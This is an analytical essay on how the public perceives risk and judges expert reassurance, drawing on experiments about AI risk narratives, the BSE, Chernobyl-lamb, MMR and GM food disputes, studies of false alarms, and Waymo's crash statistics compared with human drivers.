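Some researchers argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then answered questions about what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second answered questions about how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter, and those in the third answered all of these questions.

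The catastrophic headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that result just missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The adjustment matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and without it three or four would have looked significant by chance even if all 69 effects had been absent.

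In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, even though catastrophe included human extinction and present harms included biased decisions and job losses. The ten-point scale may have left no room to rate catastrophe higher, or people may not have taken the statements literally.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. This conclusion is about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings might still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention, even if no newspaper reader becomes less worried about fraud.

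Longer warnings can change opinions quite quickly. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles on severe risks from AI, including one that compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society less favourably and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data on confidence in testing were about 37 times as probable if confidence had changed as if it had not. But participants answered different questions about testing before and after the articles, all in the same order, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the drop. The results on loss of control were inconclusive.

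A public talk and discussion at Harvard seems to have had a larger effect. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the risk to humanity from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. An audience with a starting median of 50% is not typical, and the study had no comparison group.

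The paper interprets the results as belief updating, partly because people whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern with bad arguments. Whether the audience's new worry counts as evidence depends on what the speaker told them. Their first estimates may have been too low if the talk contained facts they had not known, but if it mainly made a familiar danger more vivid, the 20-point rise is not further evidence of that danger.

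### Does knowing more science reduce worry?

According to the deficit model, people who know more about science should be less worried about technology. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included short science quizzes, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. After taking account of age, sex and education, the researchers found that people one standard deviation above average in knowledge were, on average, only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable in their attitudes. Knowledge therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

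The link between knowledge and attitudes varied by topic. It was about 0.14 for science in general and similar for nuclear power. But general science knowledge had almost no relation to views on genetically modified (GM) food, and a slightly negative one to views on whether science can solve environmental problems. Knowledge of biology and genetics had a slightly stronger link to views on GM food, at about 0.07, which suggests that knowledge of the specific subject matters.

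Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later examined data from about 149,000 people in 144 countries. They found an association of 0.158 between knowledge and attitudes to science in general, and it was positive in every country except Morocco. But their measure of knowledge was crude. One of its three questions asked whether people had ever heard of vaccines, and another asked whether they had understood a definition the interviewer had just read out.

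These results contradict most of the strong deficit model, but they don't show that knowledge is irrelevant. The link between knowledge and attitudes to science is small, stable and found nearly everywhere. It may run in both directions, since people who like science probably learn more about it. A quiz about lasers is also a poor test of whether information helps with a particular decision. A customer could answer every question correctly and still not know who pays when her AI shopping agent makes a mistake.

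Experiments can test whether information changes attitudes by giving it to some people and not others. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that people with different cultural outlooks had similar views of nanotechnology when given no information, but those who read a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. People who valued individual freedom and accepted social hierarchy became more favourable, while people who valued equality and community saw more risk. There are similar patterns in some of the surveys that Sturgis and colleagues review, where knowledge is associated with favourable views in the population as a whole but not among conservatives or religious people.

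Groups can divide like this without either having misread the account. If it listed both medical benefits and threats to workers' health, people who weigh these differently could reasonably come to disagree more. But readers may also have accepted whatever fitted their outlook and dismissed the rest. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by asking both groups the same factual questions afterwards.

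In surveys in the United States, France and Germany, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the more strongly people opposed genetically modified food, the better they thought they understood it and the worse they did on a science quiz (*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, 2019). A leaflet is unlikely to help people who are sure they already understand the subject.

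This result fits the deficit model better than most, but it is an average, so it cannot show that any particular opponent is ignorant. It also does not show that opponents would change their minds if they learned more. Someone can fail a genetics quiz and still be right to object to a few companies owning most of the seeds. The pattern did not appear for climate change, so there is no reason to assume that it holds for AI agents.

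### Finding the beliefs that affect a decision

If general knowledge has little effect, it makes sense to look for the few facts that would change what someone does. In *Risk Communication* (2002), Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman describe a way to do this, which they call the mental models approach. A mental model here is a person's picture of how a hazard arises and what can stop it.

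The researchers first work with experts to draw a diagram of everything that affects the risk, including what the people exposed can do about it. They then interview lay people, starting with open questions such as "Tell me about this hazard" to avoid suggesting ideas to them. They compare the answers with the diagram and use a questionnaire to find out how common each gap or misconception is. After that, they write a leaflet that covers only the gaps that affect decisions, and test it on readers before distributing it.

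Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the interviews are useful. Half of any amount of radon decays in less than four days, so the problem goes away once the owner keeps more gas from entering. But some people believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, as certain chemicals do. A homeowner who believes this may see no point in testing, and statistics on lung cancer will not correct that belief.

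For the shopping agent, the diagram might start with an instruction planted on a web page, continue with the agent reading that page and paying a fraudulent shop, and end with the customer's chance of noticing the payment and getting a refund. Suppose the interviews show that most customers have no idea how a language model works, and that many wrongly believe the bank's fraud alerts cover the agent's purchases. They can manage without understanding the model, but the belief about fraud alerts needs correcting because it gives them a reason not to check their statements.

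Correcting the mistake would probably make customers more worried, but the leaflet would still have succeeded. Under the deficit model, a fall in worry is the sign that people understand, while under the mental models approach the test is whether they can make a better decision. The mental models approach therefore suits people who are too calm as well as those who are too anxious.

This approach depends on the experts' diagram, but experts can overlook what is missing from one, as the car mechanics did. When a customer's answer doesn't fit the diagram, researchers should therefore consider whether the diagram is incomplete as well as whether the customer is mistaken. If several people ask what happens when a child uses the agent, and no engineer has thought of it, they have found a new hazard. The interviews may also reveal distrust of the bank or objections to its terms, which a leaflet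 won't resolve.

### Admitting uncertainty

Companies and officials often avoid admitting uncertainty because they fear losing trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting it does reduce trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some readers saw only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

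Readers noticed the uncertainty in either form. A numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while the verbal statement reduced it more. Unlike a range, a statement such as "there is some uncertainty" doesn't show how wrong a figure might be.

If the bank's agent failed in 12 of 100,000 test purchases, for example, the bank could add that the true rate is probably between 6 and 21 per 100,000 (the usual 95% range for a count of 12, if failures are independent). That would be more honest than "12" alone and more useful than "some uncertainty remains", but the range only covers chance variation in the tests. If nobody tested the agent against planted instructions, the bank has to say so in words, because that risk can't be calculated from the 12 failures.

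Unemployment figures are also less frightening than fraud figures, and their source usually isn't selling anything, so a bank might lose more trust than a statistics office by giving a range. Some loss of trust may be appropriate, though. Someone who believed that the rate was exactly 12 was too confident in the figure, so if a range makes her a little more doubtful, her trust is better justified.

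### Telling good judgement from calm

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, when participants had nothing at stake, and what people say they will do can differ greatly from what they later do. In the Dewey experiment, between 39% and 49% of participants chose the link to the chatbot, but only 1.3% of those who had seen strange mistakes (about six people) and 3.3% of the others (about 15) went on to use it. Strange mistakes may well have put some parents off, but most of those who chose the link never used the chatbot, whichever mistakes they had seen.

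Another limitation is that Corion is fictional, so it has no true failure rate and nobody can fear it too much or too little. Experiments with fictional systems can show which features alarm people, but not whether their unease is a valid signal, which would require dangerous systems to alarm them more than safe ones.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested prompts about risk that appeared while people used a chatbot, which is closer to everyday use. After seeing them, participants thought the chatbot's answers were less likely to be correct, but their ratings of overall trust in chatbots stayed the same. One participant still had fairly high trust but was "more aware of when something may require a second look". The experiment cannot show whether participants' judgement improved, as that comment suggests, because it measured only how correct the answers seemed to them. If they became equally suspicious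 of right and wrong answers, the prompts made them more cautious but no better at spotting mistakes.

A test of whether reassurance improves judgement needs at least two agents, one reliable and one not. Suppose 60% of customers would let either agent use their card. A leaflet with friendly pictures and the word "safe" raises this to 80% for both agents. A second leaflet, with the results of an independent test, raises it to 80% for the reliable agent and lowers it to 30% for the unreliable one. Only the second leaflet helps people judge which agent to trust. But a bank that tried both leaflets on its reliable agent alone would get 80% each time, and might well choose the one with the pictures.

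## Past disputes in which the outcome is known

Old disputes about real hazards, unlike experiments with a fictional AI, can show whether people were right to be afraid, because the facts are now known. In two of the four cases below, British officials reassured the public and were wrong, and in the other two the reassurance about the facts has held up. Hindsight makes it easy to judge such cases unfairly, so it is fairer to apply the six questions to what the experts knew at the time.

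### BSE and British beef

In November 1986 government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. It had spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. People feared they could catch it from beef. Symptoms took years to appear, nobody could test a living cow for the disease, and the human illness it most resembled, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), is always fatal.

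A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. Its reasoning rested mainly on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, to which people had been exposed for some two centuries without apparent harm. But the working party added that if it was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". That November the government banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie was not known to infect. Some schools stopped serving beef. The chief medical officer declared beef safe, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras.

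On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten unusually young patients had developed a new variant of CJD, most likely from exposure to BSE before the offal ban. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed that the risk was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake. For years they had cited Southwood's report as proof that beef was safe, when it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. The wish to avoid alarm also weakened the precautions, because the government played down the offal ban's importance for health and slaughterhouses therefore had less reason to follow it strictly. In 1995 inspectors found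 pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that had already been passed as fit to eat.

Nobody knew in 1990 that the death toll would be as low as 178 in a population of about 58 million. A defender of the officials could point out that this is roughly one in 325,000, which many people would call remote, but even in 2000 scientists' projections of the eventual toll ran from under 100 to over 100,000. The public heard "safe" when the evidence could have supported "probably safe, but we may be badly wrong".

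This reassurance would have scored poorly on the six questions in 1990. The experts had no feedback yet, because the disease incubates for years and few people, if any, would have fallen ill by then even if beef was dangerous. If a dangerous disease had a 5% chance of producing a recognised human case by 1990, the absence of cases had a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence that beef was safe. The ministry that vouched for beef was also responsible for the farmers who sold it. Southwood's group had no stake in the industry, but none of its four members specialised in diseases of this kind. Outside scientists disagreed, and the best-known critic, the microbiologist Richard Lacey, feared far more deaths than have occurred.

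The public's unease was a better guide to whether beef was dangerous than to when the danger was greatest. The cat's death was new evidence, and people were right to respond to it. But the first victims had probably caught the disease in the 1980s, when few people were worried, and beef sales fell most sharply in 1996, after most of the infected meat had been eaten.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

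On 2 and 3 May 1986, a week after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, north Wales and parts of Scotland. The government assured an anxious public that there was no risk to health. On 13 May its own samples of lamb from the Cumbrian fells contained 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June ministers stopped farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering sheep for three weeks. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, one MP complained that day that newspapers had written about caesium "hot spots" three weeks earlier, and the minister said that the general pattern had become clear only when further results arrived in mid-June.

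Farmers feared for their income, and some for their families. Officials told them the restrictions would soon end. On 3 July the government released more than 1,200 Cumbrian holdings and kept the rest under restriction for another three weeks, until new samples confirmed "the expected fall" in caesium (Hansard). A week later the MP Thomas Torney asked whether unborn lambs could also be contaminated, and told the House that caesium had a half-life of 14 years. The minister replied that scientists would consider the point (Hansard). Torney was right to ask, but the half-life is actually about 30 years for caesium-137 and two for caesium-134.

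The restrictions eventually covered about 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. Twenty-one years after the accident, they still applied to 11,500 sheep on nine Cumbrian farms (grough's *Chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on*, 2007). The Independent reported that 334 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted after 26 years, shortly before the Food Standards Agency moved to end the controls from 1 June 2012.

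Radioactive decay could never have produced a fall within weeks. With a half-life of 30 years, the share of the caesium-137 that remained in 2012 was

0.5^(26/30) ≈ 55%.

The scientists based their forecast on how caesium behaves in clay soils, where minerals bind it so tightly that little of it reaches the grass. Sheep that eat clean grass get rid of most of the caesium in their bodies within weeks. But the fells are mostly peat, which binds caesium weakly, so the grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass, and their droppings returned it to the soil. Wynne's criticism of the deficit model grew partly out of interviews with these farmers. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), he traced the error to research on lowland clay, for which the scientists' model was sound.

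By February 1988 officials had learned this. When a landowners' association drew conclusions about caesium from a study of silt loam in the United States, the government answered that conditions there were "not relevant" to Britain's upland peat, and that officials were taking care not to make "premature predictions" (Hansard (1988)). Later research took account of soil differences. The model in *Monte Carlo prediction of changes in areas of west Cumbria* uses the amount of organic matter in the soil to estimate how much caesium passes into plants.

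The farmers knew things that the scientists did not. For example, officials advised them to keep lambs for longer on the valley grass, which was less contaminated, but there was too little of it and the farmers needed it for the winter. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast that had a serious fire in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Scientists blamed Chernobyl, saying they could identify its caesium by the high share of short-lived caesium-134. Wynne reports that they later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the Windscale fire. The farmers were therefore partly right about Sellafield, though it was not the only older source.

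Wynne argues that the farmers judged the scientists' credibility by how they behaved, including whether they took the farmers' knowledge of hill farming seriously. He treats this as reasonable. A farmer who cannot check a claim about isotopes can still notice that the same people gave unworkable advice about grass, which is some evidence of how reliable they are.

The six questions would have given a mixed result. Officials announced bad news when lamb exceeded the limit, so their reports of current readings deserved some trust. Their forecast had less support, because any feedback they had came from other soils. The forecast also did little to address the farmers' worry about Sellafield, or to tell them what to do with lambs they could neither sell nor feed. An outsider in June 1986 could have learned a good deal by asking whether anyone had taken measurements on peat.

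### MMR and autism

In February 1998 the surgeon Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of the children, parents or doctors linked the start of the problems to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Wakefield suggested that the vaccine inflamed the bowel, and that proteins then leaked into the blood and harmed the brain. Many parents came to fear that this routine vaccine could make their child autistic.

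The paper could not show this. As *Vaccine Safety* explains, it did not compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, and the signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the vaccine anyway. Suppose 540,000 children a year have the injection, one in 200 is autistic, and parents first notice signs at some point in the following year, with every week equally likely. Then

540,000 × 1/200 × 2/52 ≈ 104

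families a year would notice the first signs within two weeks of the injection by coincidence alone. (The assumptions are invented, but realistic ones give a similar picture.) A clinic that such families had heard of could easily find 12. These children did not arrive by chance either. *Vaccine Myth-Buster* reports that Wakefield had received money from a lawyer's office that had connections to the children in the study.

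Health officials recommended MMR throughout the dispute, but in 1998 they had less direct evidence on autism than they have now. Researchers in Finland had followed 31 children who had gut symptoms after vaccination, out of about three million doses, and found no autism after an average of nine years, according to *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?*. This finding counted against Wakefield's proposed mechanism, but the study would have missed any autistic child whose gut symptoms nobody had reported.

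Much stronger evidence came from cohort studies, which follow a large group of children and compare those who have the vaccine with those who do not. Denmark suits these studies well because its national registers record both vaccinations and diagnoses. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of all 537,303 children born there from 1991 to 1998, of whom 82% had received MMR. The vaccinated children's risk of autism was 0.92 times that of the others, with a 95% range from 0.68 to 1.24, so an increase of up to 24% was still possible. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues followed another 657,461 Danish children and narrowed the range to between 0.85 and 1.02, so any average increase is probably no more than 2%. They also found no increase in subgroups that might be vulnerable, such as children with an autistic brother or sister.

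Parents choose whether to vaccinate, so the two groups may differ in other ways. If parents who were already worried about a child's development avoided the vaccine, it would look safer than it is. The Danish researchers adjusted for several such differences, though no adjustment is perfect. Studies with other designs had consistent results. In a British comparison listed in the same review, 18.4% of autistic children in a group from before MMR was introduced had lost skills, compared with 15.6% in a group born after.

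Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010, and Wakefield lost the right to practise medicine. Meanwhile, MMR uptake in one large group of British children had fallen from 93% to 87% (*The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*), and by 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in England and Wales.

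To a parent in 1998, "there is no evidence that MMR causes autism" may have sounded just like the 1990 claim that "there is no evidence that beef is dangerous", which ministers had admitted was wrong in 1996. The six questions would have helped to tell the two apart. Autism appears within a few years of the injection, so a large effect should have been visible soon after Britain introduced MMR in 1988, but diagnoses did not jump. British officials had also shared bad news about MMR before, when they withdrew two brands in 1992 because the mumps strain in them occasionally caused meningitis. Researchers in several countries, with no stake in the British programme, also found no evidence in their own records that MMR causes autism. Uptake kept falling while the evidence of safety grew, so the worry did not follow the hazard.

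Even so, the reassurance deserved less confidence in February 1998 than at the end of 2002, when the first Danish results were out. A parent who hesitated for a few weeks in 1998 and asked what studies were under way was sensible, but one who still refused the vaccine in 2019 because they feared it caused autism was making a factual mistake, even if they also had other reasons.

### The safety of eating GM food

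Farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. People feared the food might be poisonous, cause allergies or lead to illnesses such as cancer years later. Regulators and most scientists in the field said the approved foods were as safe as conventional ones. At first they relied on chemical comparisons and animal feeding tests, many of which the companies that sold the seeds had carried out or paid for.

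In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the most thorough review. A committee of 20 went through about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe to eat than food from conventional crops. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for some 20 years, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. It found no differences in the trends for cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, food allergies or autism that suggested GM food was a cause.

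This comparison could reveal a large effect but not a small one, because the two regions also differ in diet, medicine and many other ways. If GM food raised the rate of some cancer by 1%, nobody would notice the increase in national figures. The committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect, and it warned against sweeping statements about GM crops as a group. Its finding covers the crops people had been eating, so a plant with a quite different modification needs its own tests.

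By 2016 there were fairly good reasons to trust the reassurance about GM crops. The experts had two decades of evidence, although it was weak for diseases that develop slowly. They also reported findings the industry would not have welcomed, including that some weeds had become resistant to the weedkillers used with GM crops and that the crops had not visibly sped up the growth of US yields. Their independence was less clear. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the 20 members had relevant financial interests that the review had not disclosed. Those interests are a good reason to want other reviews, but they do not explain why the disease trends looked alike.

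The reassurance's main weakness was that many people objected to something other than the risk of eating the food. A few companies own the patents on most GM seed, and their contracts usually forbid farmers to save seed from the harvest for planting. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator and planted them, knowing that most would carry a patented gene. Shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food couldn't if nobody labelled it. Organic farmers feared pollen from a neighbour's field.

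Feeding studies are not relevant to any of these complaints. A person can accept every finding in the 2016 review and still think nobody should own a staple crop. The committee did not think mandatory labels were justified to protect health, but it noted that the decision to require them involves social and economic choices that go beyond safety.

People with such objections sometimes have a reason to present them as fears about safety. If the law lets a regulator refuse a crop only because it is dangerous, someone who dislikes the crop's patents will get a hearing only by calling the crop dangerous. The public's stated fears are therefore a less reliable signal of danger.

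### Counting the false alarms

The two failures and two successes here don't show how often official reassurance is wrong, because the cases were chosen for what they illustrate, and such collections are usually lopsided. Suppose officials reassure the public 1,000 times and are wrong ten times. If people remember all ten failures but only ten of the 990 successes, half of the reassurances they remember will have been false, though the true share is 1%. The record of warnings is skewed in the same way, because those that came true lead to books and inquiries, while most of the others are forgotten.

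The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes only case studies of dangers that somebody had warned of and nobody had acted on in time. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Other writers have collected alleged false alarms, often to argue against regulation.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked those collections. They gathered 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm and compared each with the scientific reviews available. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there. Two of the three gave a fuller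 account in 2013 (Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*). Their list of all 88 cases breaks down like this:

| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, GM organisms, BSE |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
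| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the project an excellent idea but objected to how the team had sorted the cases. Cox argued that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. They had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and doubtful statistical associations as proof of cause. For dioxin, they had counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of danger. They had also required high confidence in the absence of harm before calling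 a case a false alarm, but had set no matching threshold for a real risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and say they published their criteria so that others could try.

An opinion piece from Cambridge Network also objects that the definition excludes any alarm on which no government acted. The MMR scare does not count as a false positive because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though the fear was unfounded, fewer children were vaccinated, and measles returned. (Hansen and Tickner also say that the suspected cause was thimerosal, a mercury preservative, which MMR has never contained.) If all 11 alarms without regulation were unfounded, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 15. That is too many, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, but four is too few if the subject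 is public worry and not only regulation.

Three of the four disputes in this section appear among the 88, and Hansen and Tickner's 2013 review counts none of them as a false alarm. For GM food, this is partly because the review considered GM organisms as a whole, including their effects on the environment, and came before the 2016 review. Somebody had called BSE a false alarm, and Hansen and Tickner still listed that question as open long after more than 170 people had died. Their categories seem to have hidden clear answers both where the alarm was false and where it was justified.

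However carefully it is sorted, the list cannot show how often alarms in general are false, because it contains only cases that somebody had already called false alarms and thought worth writing about. It leaves out thousands of minor scares and most of the warnings that proved correct. Hansen and colleagues found that about a third of the listed alarms were real, which is embarrassing for the people who compiled the original collections even if only half of those judgements are right. Successful precautions can also make a real alarm look false. Critics put the destruction of the ozone layer on the list, but the worst of the damage never came because governments had already restricted the chemicals responsible.

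Experts raised one of the four alarms that the review does count as false. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of 1918, and leading experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole US population. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never arrived, but the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people who received it. That would be 200 to 400 cases, compared with fewer than 40 at the ordinary rate. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the official minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

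Saccharin became suspect because it gave rats bladder cancer, and the US Department of Agriculture mistakenly expected corn blight to devastate a second harvest. Public reluctance played a large part in only one of the four false alarms, food irradiation. The other three began with experts, so the review provides little evidence of how often ordinary people's unease is mistaken.

### What four cases can support

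Four chosen cases cannot establish a failure rate. Replacing MMR with the Boeing 737 MAX, which its maker defended as safe until after a second fatal crash, would raise the count from two failures in four to three, though nothing about officials or the public would have changed. But a single case can refute a claim that something never happens. BSE shows that sincere officials with a respectable scientific report behind them can still describe a risk incorrectly, and MMR shows that widespread, heartfelt worry among the people most affected can be unfounded.

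The cases also show that the phrase "no evidence of harm" can have very different support. It meant little for beef in 1990, because harm would not yet have appeared, and little for sheep in June 1986, because the evidence came from other soils. For MMR, by the end of 2002, researchers had looked at half a million children, enough to reveal a sizeable effect. Anyone can ask what evidence supports the phrase before the outcome of a dispute is known.

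It is harder to say whether the six questions would have identified the false reassurances in advance. They seem to separate beef from MMR quite well, but it is easy to find warning signs in a reassurance that is known to have failed. A proper test would start with statements selected without regard to their outcomes, such as every statement in Hansard in 1990 in which a minister called a product or practice safe. People who did not know the outcomes would score each statement on the six questions, using only documents from that year, and others would then check whether it had proved true. Most of the statements would probably turn out to be true, and the test would show whether the few false ones had scored worse.

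## Driverless cars: public fear beside a measured crash record

Outsiders can check companies' assurances about driverless taxis while people are still arguing over whether the cars are safe. Companies that run them in the United States must report their crashes to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The largest, Alphabet's Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Anyone can therefore work out its crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

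The motoring organisation AAA surveyed US drivers in January 2025 and found that 61% were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one, according to My Central Oregon's *AAA*.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison includes every crash, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's researchers take the human rates from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police.

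| Crashes with... | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| an injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

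Waymo is vouching for its own product, as the bank did for its shopping agent. But it publishes a list of the crashes with the regulator's reference numbers, so other people can recount them.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. When they were unsure, they counted the crash.

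They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%). Crashes known to have caused a nonfatal injury were 81% less common (68% to 89%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, without using mileage. This method cannot produce a crash rate, but it reports results in the same direction as the studies that do.

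Waymo and the IIHS disagree much more about human drivers' crash rate than about Waymo's. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars operate, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Across all the cities, the two rates are 3.77 and 1.49. Using the lower rate as the benchmark for Waymo's own 0.67 cuts the reduction from 82% to about 55%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, which counts every alleged injury, but it gives an idea of how much the estimated benefit depends on the benchmark.

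Waymo's injury figures also look better partly because its cars sometimes drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS counted, the Waymo was empty. But this can't explain most of the difference, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo's airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the age of cars in a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Drunk driving is harder to exclude, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating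 human drivers does not make a car "safe", and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the human level of safety an "unlivable standard". Someone who agrees can accept every figure in the table and still want driverless cars to meet a higher standard.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive for a long time without one. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, an equally dangerous fleet would drive n miles without a death with probability e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, we need that probability to be 5% or less, so

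n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this calculation in 2016, when such a distance seemed hopelessly long. By the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than four million miles short of it. Waymo had driven about 51 million miles in the previous three months, or about four million a week, so it should have passed 275 million in early July. The human death rate has also risen since RAND's calculation. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a 2022 rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the required distance to 224 million miles.

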